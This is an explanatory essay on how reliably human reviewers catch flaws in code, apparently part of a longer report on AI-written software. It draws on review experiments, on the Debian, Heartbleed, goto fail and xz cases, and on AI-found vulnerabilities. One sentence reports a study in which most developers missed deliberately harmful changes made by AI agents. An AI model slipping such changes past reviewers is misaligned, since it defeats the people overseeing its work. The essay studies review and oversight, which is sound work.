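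The new version has also done well in use. By Sumner's count, it fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release. Prisma, a company that runs Bun in its cloud service, ran the same script on both versions. The old one used more than 900 MiB of memory after about 96 rounds, while the new one peaked at roughly 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and Willison confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy. The first stable release followed on August 20, according to the team's announcement, *Bun 1.4* (2026).

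After the merge, the team put the code through 11 rounds of AI security review and added round-the-clock fuzzing of every parser, the parts of Bun that read code and data files. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. Claude writes a fix for each bug this fuzzing finds, and people review the fixes. There had been about 15 of them. The Bun team thus still has people read AI-written changes when there are few enough to read.

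Kelley (2026) makes the sharpest objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asking why anyone should trust the tests with a million unreviewed lines of Rust when they missed so many bugs in the Zig code. Kelley created Zig and is openly hostile to Sumner, but the argument doesn't depend on that hostility. "Unreviewed" is an exaggeration, since Sumner read some of the code and models read all of it. But Kelley has a point about the tests, because they missed the regressions.

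Bun had an old version that showed the right behaviour and tests that recorded it in great detail, which most new programs lack. The invoice program has only 500 old decisions by clerks, none of which involved a split job. The port is good evidence that machines can check whether new code does what old code did, but much weaker evidence that they can tell when a company has asked for the wrong thing, such as a spending limit that a split job gets around.

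### The facts in dispute

Monperrus, like Mitchell and colleagues, observes that people who approve a constant flow of AI output soon stop examining it. Monperrus would stop having people read routine changes, while Mitchell and colleagues would redesign the job so that people can do it properly. The choice between them depends partly on how many flaws a careful, rested reader finds. If such a reader finds few, OWASP's rule gives the company somebody to hold responsible but little protection against a bad payment.

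If careful readers find a lot, it matters how quickly their performance falls as the work piles up. A colleague with one 300-line program to approve has a very different workload from an engineer on Lopopolo's team, which averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer each day. However poorly people perform, replacing them with machines makes the program safer only if the machines catch more mistakes, including the kinds that the model writing the code tends to make. McCarthy and Lopopolo both say their methods work, but neither reports how many flaws got through.

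## How many flaws human reviewers find

Researchers judge reviewers by their detection rate, the share of the known flaws in a piece of code that a reviewer finds. In experiments with current review methods, the share of people who found a given security flaw at first reading ranged from 3% to about two-thirds, depending on the kind of flaw and what the researchers had asked people to look for. Some older figures are higher, but they come from a much more demanding procedure than approving a pull request.

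### From inspections to pull requests

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes how teams at IBM inspected programs. A good-sized team had four people: the program's designer, the programmer who wrote the code, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. Each member first studied the material alone, along with lists of the errors found most often in recent inspections. Then they met, and one person talked the others through the logic, covering every branch at least once. The team only looked for errors and left the repairs for later. Sessions lasted two hours at most, because teams found fewer errors after that. The moderator then had to make sure every error was fixed, and if the repairs changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

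Fagan suggested a pace of 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. At that pace, the 300-line invoice program would take each of the four people about four and a half hours, or nearly 18 hours in total. Those rates were for operating-system software, and Fagan reports that inspections of a business program at the insurer Aetna went four to six times as fast. Even at that speed, the invoice program would need several hours of combined work from the four people.

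The Aetna program had 4,439 statements. Inspections of its design and code found 82% of its known errors, early testing found the other 18%, and no more appeared in the first six months of use. These results come from only one program, written by two programmers. Fagan cautioned that IBM's own figures depended on many factors and could not represent every situation.

Review today is lighter than inspection. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, describe it as asynchronous, usually with quick feedback from a small number of people. The colleague who reviews the invoice program opens the pull request when they have time, reads the changed lines on a screen, writes some comments and approves. Nobody sets the pace or checks that they follow every branch. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, point out that this lighter process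 dropped the checks meant to keep inspections reliable. Its results are less predictable, and findings about inspections don't transfer to it easily. The head of accounts therefore can't assume a colleague's approval means 82% of the errors are gone.

Most experiments on modern review also predate AI-written code. In the main ones, from 2021 and 2022, researchers wrote short Java programs themselves and planted flaws in them. A model may make other kinds of mistakes, and its code may be harder to follow, as the generated functions that Trooskens and colleagues measured probably were. *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), a study of over 100 developers working with AI agents, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, found that 94% of the developers did not notice deliberately harmful changes.

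### Flaws that reviewers see and flaws they miss

The doctoral dissertation *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a study in which 30 paid reviewers searched a small web application for security flaws. The application had seven known flaws, and no reviewer found them all. Overall effectiveness was low and varied a lot between reviewers, but neither experience nor education predicted who would do well. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so a long list of comments may take someone else a good deal of time to sort through.

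These reviewers knew they were looking for security flaws. An ordinary reviewer of the invoice program may not be thinking about security. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) tested people in that position. Its 146 participants reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' vacations. The researchers told them only that the study was meant to improve code review. For 80 participants, the change contained an opening for SQL injection. The other 66 received a version that accepted a number from the user without checking its range, so someone could enter a negative number and profit from it. Both flaws are cases of improper input validation, in which a program trusts outside data without checking that it is safe.

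Of the 80 reviewers given code with the SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it. Only 14 of the 66 given code with the unchecked number found that flaw, or 21% (the paper's text gives 18%, which doesn't match its counts). The two flaws have similar causes and fixes, but programmers know the pattern of SQL injection from textbooks and can recognise it on sight. An unchecked number doesn't look wrong until the reader imagines what a user might type.

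The invoice program has a flaw of this harder kind, since a credit note's negative amount passes the spending check. If the colleague is like the participants in this experiment, they have perhaps a one-in-five chance of finding it.

The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. After this warning, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only seven of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did. Sixty of the 146 participants, or 41%, never found the vulnerability in the code they reviewed. Eight of those who missed the unchecked number said they had mistaken a different bug for the vulnerability. The researchers had planted this ordinary bug to see whether people were making an effort, and about half of all participants found it in the first review.

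Records from a real project show a similar pattern. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied Chromium OS, the open-source project behind the operating system on Google's Chromebooks. They compared 516 reviews that caught a security flaw with 374 that let one through, and sorted the flaws by type. These are some of the commonest:

| Type of flaw | Caught in review | Missed in review |
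|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between tasks that run at once | 109 | 13 |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 |
| Improper input validation | 9 | 72 |
| Improper access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

These numbers don't give an overall detection rate, because the researchers gathered the caught and missed flaws from different records. The numbers also leave out undiscovered flaws. But the differences between types are too large to be chance. Paul and colleagues attribute them to how much a reviewer has to know about the rest of the program. A reviewer can see a dangerous function in a single line, but to find a missing access check, they have to know who can reach that part of the program and what another part has already checked. Certain flaws are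 also hard to see without running the code.

It is hard to say whether the colleague at the invoice company would do better or worse than the people in the experiments. The participants were volunteers with no stake in the code, rewarded with a $5 donation to charity. The colleague knows the company, can question the head of accounts and can take a week. But the changes in the experiments were short and self-contained, and the researchers excluded the results of people who had barely tried. The company could plant known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, to measure what share its own reviewer finds, although the result would cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

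### What the reviewer is looking for

Many people in the 2021 experiment said they had missed the flaw because they were paying attention to something else. Braz and several of the same researchers tested this explanation a year later in an experiment reported in *Less is More*. They asked 150 people to review 160 lines of code that register new users on a website. The code had two security flaws. When the database reported an error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old hash function that attackers can now break quickly.

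One group received ordinary instructions. Another was told that the researchers were interested in security problems and read a definition of a vulnerability. Two more groups received the same security instructions and a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions adapted from OWASP's code review guide, and the other had seven, all relevant to this change.

| Instructions | Participants | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
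|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security flaws | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Same request, 22-question checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Same request, seven-question checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues report that the request made people eight times likelier to find a vulnerability, but this figure is a ratio of odds, which are successes divided by failures. Counting both flaws together, the group with ordinary instructions had 8 successes and 58 failures, while the other three groups had 127 successes and 107 failures. The odds rose about eightfold, but the share of flaws found rose from 12% to 54%, about four and a half times as high, which is still a very large effect for a sentence or two of instructions.

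The checklists did not significantly improve detection, even though both contained questions that pointed to the two flaws. This is a little surprising, since checklists were part of Fagan's method and some studies of inspections found that they helped. Perhaps people who are already looking for security flaws don't need the reminder, or perhaps a question such as whether the code uses a safe hash function doesn't help someone who doesn't know which ones are safe.

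The participants' own explanations support the second possibility. In the group with ordinary instructions, the most common reason for missing the logged password was that they were focused on other things, and one person admitted concentrating on structure and readability. Only one person in the group asked to look for security flaws gave that reason, while six said they had simply overlooked the password and four said they lacked the knowledge or experience. For MD5, lack of knowledge was the main reason in both groups. Asking for a security review can therefore redirect reviewers' attention, but it can't supply missing knowledge, such as the fact that MD5 is out of date.

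Specific knowledge seems to matter more than general experience. The only person to find the logged password without being asked worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs. Two security engineers who tried the review before the experiment began each found both flaws. This fits the Berkeley result, if years of programming do not reliably teach people about security. When choosing a reviewer, the head of accounts may learn more by asking what payment errors the person has dealt with than by asking how long they have been writing JavaScript.

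Developers may also overestimate how much attention they give to security. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) surveyed 182 people with code review experience, most of whom worked on software where security matters. Nine mentioned security when asked what kinds of problem they looked for, but once the survey raised the subject, 111 said they always considered it. These answers are self-reported, but they agree with the experimental results. Respondents most often mentioned a lack of training and knowledge as a difficulty, and about two-thirds said their companies provided no security training.

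Eight respondents to the same survey mentioned outside packages as a reason reviewers cannot find some flaws. The code of such packages is often not in the project for reviewers to read, and the invoice program's project contains the code of none of its 43 packages. Reviewers may also assume that a danger is someone else's concern. In the experiment with the registration code, three people who missed MD5 said that finding it was not part of their job, and one of them expected a separate security assessment.

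Pointing reviewers at particular lines can waste their attention. Yang and colleagues describe a controlled study in which expert developers worked with reviews written by a language model. The developers looked where the model's comments directed them and reported more minor problems, but they did not find more of the serious ones or save any time. Asking people to look for security flaws leaves them free to search the whole change, which may be why it worked so much better, though the two experiments differ too much to compare directly.

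The invoice company could easily apply the main result by asking the colleague who reviews the code to look for ways a supplier might receive money the company does not owe. Nobody has tested that wording, and the experiment covered only two flaws, both about passwords. But a colleague thinking about suppliers' tricks seems more likely to wonder about negative amounts than one judging whether the code is tidy.

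### The order of files and the size of a change

Review tools such as GitHub list the files in a change alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether reviewers are more likely to miss a flaw at the bottom of the list. They gave 106 people a change with five files of about 50 lines each and planted one bug in the first file and another in the last. For some participants, they swapped those two files.

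One bug was in a discount rule. According to the code's documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the program tested for levels greater than 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. The invoice program could easily contain the same mistake, for example by approving invoices of exactly $10,000, which should go to a clerk. When the file with the discount rule came first, 61% of people (34 of 56) found the bug, compared with 36% (18 of 50) when it came last. The paper reports this as 64% lower odds.

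The other bug was a missing instruction that caused the program to overcharge for shipping to the UK. Of the people who saw it first, 52% found it, compared with 43% of those who saw it last, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence for an effect on detection therefore comes from one bug, though two other measurements support it. Participants had the first file on their screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Across 219,476 pull requests from 138 projects, files further down the list received fewer comments, even after the researchers allowed for the size of each file's changes and whether it contained tests.

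Fregnan and colleagues suggest that attention declines during a review, or that reviewers use up their working memory on the first files. Yet nearly three-quarters of the participants said that the position of the discount bug had not affected whether they found it. Whatever the order, each bug was missed by about half of the participants, and 30 of the 106 found neither.

It is less clear how much the order of files affects the finished software. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects and checked which files later needed a bug fix. The share that did rose from 56.7% for files at the top of the list to 61.5% for those in thirtieth place. The difference is small, and files near the end of the alphabet may differ from the others in ways unrelated to review.

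Rahman and colleagues found a clearer effect of size on attention. Each additional file in a pull request reduced the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%. Files were least likely to need a later fix when the pull request contained around ten files, and more likely when it was very small or very large. Very small pull requests may do worse because a reviewer who sees only one or two files lacks the context to judge them. Files that received more comments were no less likely to need fixing afterwards, so the head of accounts can't conclude from many comments that a review went well. The comments may still have been useful, since difficult code may attract both comments and bugs.

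In Chromium OS, reviewers were more likely to miss a security flaw when a change affected many folders. They were more likely to catch one when the review took longer, when they had often reviewed the same file before, and when the change was a bug fix, which may make people more careful. Contrary to what Paul and colleagues expected, the people who had done the most reviews were more likely to miss flaws. They may have been tired or rushed, or their experience may have had little to do with security. In the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, however, people who reviewed code more often were better at finding the planted flaw. Both results could be right, because participants in the experiment reviewed a single short change with no time limit, while the busiest reviewers on a large project have a queue.

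The invoice program avoids some of these problems because it is small. It has 300 lines, about twice as many as the changes in the security experiments, and might fit in two or three files. The colleague could also read it twice, starting from a different file each time.

### What more reviewers would add

If one reviewer misses so much, the company could ask for several. Suppose each reviewer has a probability of 0.3 of finding any given flaw, and they work independently. Three reviewers all miss the flaw with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, so at least one finds it with probability 0.657. With ten reviewers, that probability rises to 0.97.

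This calculation assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find, which the experiments contradict. Suppose instead that each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each flaw in the easier half and never finds the others. One reviewer still finds 30% of all flaws on average, so a company that measured only the average could not tell the two situations apart. Three reviewers together find each easier flaw with probability 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, so on average they find 0.936 ÷ 2 = 0.468, or 46.8%, of all flaws. Ten reviewers find just under 50%, and adding more cannot raise the average above 50%.

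Real flaws are seldom so easy or so completely hidden, but the registration code comes fairly close. Among reviewers with ordinary instructions, 21% found MD5 and 3% found the logged password. By the same formula, three of them working independently would have about a 51% chance of finding the first and a 9% chance of finding the second. One reviewer who had been asked to look for security flaws did better on both, at 61% and 46%. To match that reviewer on the logged password, the company would need about 20 people with ordinary instructions. That figure is very rough because only one participant found the logged password without being asked to look for security flaws, but it suggests that asking reviewers to look for them helps more than adding a second or third approval.

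Reviewers of the same pull request are often not independent. They can see each other's comments, and a reviewer who sees that a trusted colleague has approved the change may read it less carefully. In Chromium OS, the number of reviewers made no significant difference to whether they caught a security flaw. The earlier studies that Braz and colleagues summarise in their 2021 paper disagree. Several linked more reviewers with better security, but a study of the Chromium project found the opposite. Projects may assign more people to changes that look risky, which would hide some of the benefit of extra reviewers.

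Extra reviewers are most useful when they know different things. The mistake at exactly $10,000 is visible in the code, and another programmer would have a fair chance of finding it. The negative credit note is harder, but somebody who has worked with supplier accounts might think of it. The split job, with its four small invoices, does not appear in the code, because the program does exactly what the request said. A third JavaScript programmer given the same request and 300 lines would probably approve the program too, but a clerk who has seen suppliers split jobs could spot the problem from a plain description of the rule.

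## Flaws that passed review and stayed hidden

Researchers who plant flaws in an experiment know which ones the reviewers missed. Nobody has a full list of the flaws in real software, so one that gets past a reviewer may remain until someone finds it by accident, goes looking for it or uses it in an attack. Three famous mistakes and one act of sabotage show how this can happen.

### Debian's predictable keys

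Encryption relies on secret keys, which programs make from random numbers so that nobody can guess them. Many programs make these keys with OpenSSL, an open-source library (code for other programs to use) that encrypts connections between computers. OpenSSL mixes unpredictable data into a pool and draws its random numbers from that pool.

In April 2006 a Debian user reported that Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, was raising warnings about this part of OpenSSL. *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* (Edge, 2008) reports that Kurt Roeckx, a Debian developer, traced the warnings to two lines of code. He asked on an OpenSSL mailing list whether he could remove them, and said he had no idea what effect this would have on the random numbers. Someone with an OpenSSL email address replied, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them."

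One of the lines was safe to remove, but the other put the unpredictable data into the pool. With both gone, the random numbers depended only on the process ID, a number the operating system gives each running program. As Cox (2008) explains in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*, Debian machines could then make only 32,767 different keys of any given type and size for SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote server. That is few enough for an attacker to try them all.

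It is debatable whether anyone reviewed this change. Two people answered Roeckx's question, but Cox thinks the OpenSSL developer probably did so without opening the code. The message quoted the two lines, which look almost identical, without naming the functions they came from. Cox also accepted a reader's point that the developer might have been agreeing to a temporary change for debugging, not one that Debian would release. Roeckx never sent the finished change to OpenSSL. Microsoft's *More proof that crypto should be left to the experts* quotes the team as saying later that if he had, they "would have fallen about laughing" and then told him it was a terrible idea. The case is therefore better evidence against informal approval than against code review.

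Debian released the first flawed version on 17 September 2006 and announced the flaw on 13 May 2008, nearly 20 months later. The announcement, Weimer's *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (2008), credits Luciano Bello with the discovery. By Bello's own account, which another developer quoted in a comment on Cox's article, he found the flaw by accident when he needed a lot of prime numbers and kept getting the same ones. Ordinary tests were unlikely to catch the flaw, because the numbers from any single run looked random and the problem appeared only when somebody compared one run with another.

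An administrator at a marketing company in Reno had come close to finding the bug in 2007. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) recounts that over half of the company's newest Debian servers had the same SSH key. The administrator set up more servers to find out why, but each extra command the administrator typed changed the process IDs, so the new servers got different keys. Unable to reproduce the problem, the administrator replaced the duplicate keys and stopped investigating.

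### Heartbleed

Heartbleed, another flaw in OpenSSL, did go through a code review. Robin Seggelmann, an outside contributor, submitted a feature called heartbeats, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. Seggelmann's code did not check that the stated length was correct. If someone sent one word and gave its length as 60,000 characters, the other computer would return the word along with whatever came next in its memory, which might include passwords or secret keys.

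Stephen Henson, a member of OpenSSL's core team, added the feature on New Year's Eve 2011. The commit message, Henson (2011), names Seggelmann as the submitter and includes the line "Reviewed by: steve". According to the Los Angeles Times (2014), Seggelmann later said that he had forgotten to check the length and that the reviewer had missed this too. In *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, Wheeler (2014) classes the mistake as improper input validation. This is one of the types of flaw that Chromium OS reviewers most often missed. It is hard to see because every line on the screen may be correct, so the reviewer has to notice that a line is missing.

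OpenSSL released the feature containing the Heartbleed flaw on 14 March 2012, and the public learned of the flaw just over two years later, on 7 April 2014. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimate in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that it initially affected between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular websites. According to Wheeler, only one person was working on OpenSSL full time when the flaw became known.

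Two groups then found it within two weeks of each other. Neel Mehta, a security researcher at Google, found it on 21 March by reading OpenSSL's connection code "line by line" (quoted in ForAllSecure's *The Fuzzing Files*). Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it on 2 April by fuzzing.

Henson missed the flaw while deciding whether to accept a new feature, and Mehta found it while reading the code for security flaws. Braz and colleagues found a similar difference when they asked reviewers to look for vulnerabilities. But Mehta's discovery is a single success, and nobody knows how many other people read the same lines during those two years without noticing the flaw.

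### Apple's "goto fail"

Mehta had gone looking partly because of a flaw that Apple had fixed a month earlier. Many programs on iPhones and Macs used Apple's code to confirm that they had reached the real website. The code ran several steps, each followed by the instruction "goto fail", which sent the program to the end if that step had gone wrong. In one place the instruction appeared twice. The second copy did not depend on any step, so the program always jumped to the end there, skipped the check that mattered and reported success. Someone who controlled part of the network could then read or alter traffic that users thought was secure.

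A day after Apple fixed the flaw, Google engineer Adam Langley explained it in *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014), a post on his blog ImperialViolet. The flaw was in Mac software from version 10.9 and in at least some versions of iOS 6, the iPhone system that Apple released in September 2012, so some iPhones may have had it for about 17 months. Apple publishes this code, so anyone could have found the flaw during that time.

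Unlike the other two mistakes, this one is visible without knowing the rest of the program, since the same line appears twice in a row. Langley was confident that two of his own colleagues would have caught it in review, but had no idea how Apple reviewed its code. In the announcement quoted in *goto fail* (2014), Apple said only that it had restored "missing validation steps", not how it had found the problem. Langley believed it was a mistake, though *Was the iOS SSL Flaw Deliberate?* (2014) raised the possibility of sabotage and noted that Apple could probably find out from its own logs. Apple has not said publicly whether anyone reviewed the change, so goto fail, which people often cite as a failure of code review, could equally be a case where no review took place.

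Automated tools could have caught the flaw with little effort. Langley tried two common compilers, which turn source code into programs, with the setting that supposedly turns on all warnings. Neither produced a warning about the code that could never run. One had a separate warning for this problem, but programmers had to know about it and switch it on.

### The xz backdoor

The flaw in xz Utils, a set of free file-compression tools included in most Linux systems, was deliberate. Two versions released in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor, a hidden way in, that could have compromised SSH logins. They were released by a maintainer, one of the people who run a project and approve its changes, who had spent about two years earning the project's trust. Andres Freund, the engineer who exposed the backdoor, thought the maintainer was probably directly involved, although an intruder might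 have taken over the maintainer's computer.

Reading the public code would not have been enough to find the xz backdoor. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that part of it existed only in the packaged files that the project released, not in the repository where people would normally read the source. Even someone who reviewed every line in the repository would not have reviewed the same program that users installed. Rebuilding released software from its source is a separate safeguard against this.

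Freund was not reviewing xz when he found the backdoor. He had noticed that SSH logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processing power, and Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) adds that they were slow. He also followed up errors from Valgrind, the tool whose warnings a developer had silenced in 2006, breaking OpenSSL. Freund published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first bad release.

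### How long flaws usually last

All four of these flaws were shorter-lived than average. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos et al., 2022) measured how long security flaws stayed in large open-source projects before developers fixed them. The exact change that introduced a flaw is hard to identify, so the researchers worked backward from the lines each fix altered and estimated averages over large samples. Flaws lasted about four years on average, but about two in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and about seven in OpenSSL.

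Heartbleed was in OpenSSL's code for two years and three months, a short time for an OpenSSL flaw. It became famous because it exposed so many websites. People who know only the famous cases might therefore underestimate how long an ordinary flaw lasts.

Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that the lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, so a flaw's chance of being fixed in the coming year is about the same however long it has survived. With an average lifetime of four years, that chance is 1 − e^(−1/4), or about 22%. Half of the flaws would be fixed within 2.8 years, but 8% would remain after ten. With OpenSSL's seven-year average, the yearly chance is about 13%.

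This matters for frozen code because people tend to trust a program that has run for years without trouble. If the pattern holds, a flaw that has survived five years is no closer to being discovered than a new one. The head of accounts could not conclude from five years without trouble that the invoice program had no flaws left, or that any remaining flaws would soon surface.

The invoice program might do worse than these averages. Large open-source projects attract outsiders who look for flaws, as Mehta did, and have users who notice oddities, as Bello and Freund did. Only one colleague may ever read the invoice program's 300 lines, and the first outsider to study how it behaves could be a dishonest supplier. But a small program has fewer places where a flaw could go unnoticed, and an overpayment appears in the accounts.

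### Old flaws that AI found in 2026

The averages include only flaws that somebody found and fixed, so they leave out any still hidden. In 2026 AI tools began to uncover some very old ones. Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance. According to Anthropic's security researchers, many were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

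If flaw lifetimes followed an exponential curve with a four-year average, fewer than 1% of flaws would last 20 years. Anthropic does not say what share of the flaws it found were that old, and it may have had the model search unusually old code. But its results suggest that the earlier measurements missed a group of long-lived flaws because no person had found them.

It is less clear how many of the thousands other people have confirmed. When Anthropic announced the results, it published technical details for only some of the flaws that developers had already patched. This is normal practice, since publishing the rest would help attackers. A pilot project by GitHub and Microsoft gives some idea of how much checking can reduce such a count. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) reports that the pilot turned thousands of raw AI findings into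 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, about one finding in 20 became a report. The rest were not necessarily false, because a raw list may include duplicates and trivial bugs, but a raw count is not a count of confirmed flaws.

The most serious discovery of the year was in PHP, a programming language that nearly 70% of websites use. In October 2026, governments urged website owners to install a fix for two flaws that could let an attacker take over a server without a password. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that both flaws had existed for decades and that researchers found them partly with an OpenAI model. Some sites, including certain Wikipedia services, went offline until their owners could install the fix.

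According to the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, an outside security audit found one of these flaws in 2024, so Sabin is not quite right to present them all as flaws that people had missed for decades. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, quotes the foundation's explanation of the delay in fixing it: every possible fix risked breaking other software or causing new problems, few developers knew that part of the code well enough, and nobody knew of a way to take over a server with the flaw. Work on a fix stopped and restarted for months. The foundation called this "a structural failure", as Constantin (2026) reports in an article of that name. The flaw got serious attention only in August 2026, after AI companies reviewed the code.

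Epoch AI, a research group, distinguishes finding a weakness from working out how to exploit it. In 2024 the auditors had found the flaw but had not worked out how to exploit it, so the project did not treat it as urgent. A reviewer's discovery protects nobody until someone acts on it. If the colleague at the invoice company writes "what about credit notes?" in a comment and the head of accounts puts it off, the program is no safer than if the colleague had missed the problem.

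### Why famous failures cannot give a failure rate

If programmers submit 1,000 serious flaws to a group of projects, 100 get through when reviewers stop 900 of them, and 500 get through when reviewers stop only half. In either case, the public might hear about three or four. A company deciding how much to rely on review would want to know which case is real, but it can't work that out from the publicized flaws alone.

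The number of flaws that reviewers catch is hard to get because a successful review is uneventful. Someone leaves a comment, the programmer changes a line, and the flaw never reaches a user. Paul and colleagues could study such catches only because Chromium OS keeps its old reviews. The AI discoveries show that many flaws got past everyone who had read the code, but not how many flaws those readers stopped.

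Flaws are also more likely to become well known in some kinds of software than in others. OpenSSL and xz are open source, so anyone can look up who approved a change and when. When a company keeps its records private, as Apple does, outsiders may learn that a flaw existed but nothing about the review. Flaws in small private programs like the invoice program rarely become public.

The experiments with planted flaws are therefore a better guide to how often review fails. The famous cases are more useful for showing what happened after flaws passed review. Bello and Freund found theirs while doing other work, and only Mehta is known to have found one by reading the code. The invoice company could similarly find a flaw by luck when it checks payments against supplier statements. That depends on somebody explaining every mismatch, and the administrator in Reno did not pursue the one on screen.

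### What freezing would have done

In the Debian case, freezing could have helped or harmed, depending on when it happened. Servers that stayed on Debian's previous stable release never had the flaw. Anyone who froze the next release kept the flaw, and fixing the code later was not enough because the weak keys were still in use. Weimer told users to recreate every key that the bad versions had generated.

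The same was true of Heartbleed. A site that had frozen an older version of OpenSSL, without the heartbeat feature, was safe from this flaw, but one that had frozen the new version was in danger as soon as the flaw was announced. Durumeric and colleagues saw the first attempts to exploit it less than 24 hours later, yet almost two months after the announcement, 3% of the encrypted sites among the top million were still vulnerable. A company that freezes its software therefore needs a way to approve an urgent fix within hours, which leaves little time for a careful review.

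Freezing an application would not have protected it from goto fail. The flaw was in the operating system, so an unchanged program that relied on Apple's code became vulnerable when the system changed, and safe again when Apple fixed the flaw. Chrome and Firefox were not affected because they used a different encryption library.

Freezing would have helped most against the xz backdoor, which became public after about five weeks. A company that waited two months before considering a new version would never have installed the backdoor. But anyone who read the code in the repository and approved one of the backdoored versions in early March would have kept the backdoor by freezing that version.

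When a flaw is as old as those in OpenBSD and PHP, there may be no earlier version worth going back to. Freezing the code preserves the flaw, however carefully the company does it. The credit-note mistake in the invoice program is similar, because it has been there since the model wrote the first version.

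## What the volume of AI-written code does to reviewers

The colleague who reviews the invoice program has one change to read and a week to read it. If the program works well, the reviewing work will grow. The head of accounts will want similar programs for expense claims and refunds, every correction to a frozen program will need a new approval, and a model can write the next version in minutes. Most experiments on detecting flaws gave people one short change and no deadline. Several studies from 2026 cover reviewers with a queue of changes, but they record how people review, not how many flaws they miss.

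### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what followed, using records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and logs of who used the AI tools and when.

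The company reached its target in the tenth month. Its average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate AI's effect, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate was that AI, at April 2026 levels of use, had raised a developer's output by about 46%. The rest of the increase reached everyone at about the same time, so the researchers couldn't determine how much of it AI caused. By April 2026, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

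The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each person had about twice as many to review. The company made up the difference mainly with AI reviewers, which soon reviewed more pull requests than people did.

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
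| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval but no written comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The share of silent approvals held steady at about half, so nearly all the human review that disappeared was review with written comments. But the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have approved the additional code without comment or left it to automated review.

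The change looks larger in numbers of pull requests than in percentages. If the shares in the table apply to early 2025 and April 2026, 61 of every 100 pull requests in early 2025 got no written comment from a person. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 at the start, and about 245 of them would have gotten no such comment, four times as many as before.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read 40 lines closely and had nothing to say, or may have spent five seconds on them. Nobody looking at the record later can tell which happened. Under a freeze, either approval is enough to let the new version run.

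Reviews also got slower. He and his colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-authored ones took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. Among merged pull requests that got a written human review, the slowest tenth once took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered, but mainly because fewer changes went through written human review.

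### Whether more faults got through

He and colleagues looked for signs that so much less written review was letting worse code through, and found none.

The first measure was reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. As human review thinned out, reverts made up a slightly smaller share of the company's pull requests. They also didn't become a larger share of a developer's work after that developer started using AI. If the missing review comments had been stopping many serious faults, engineers should have been undoing more changes.

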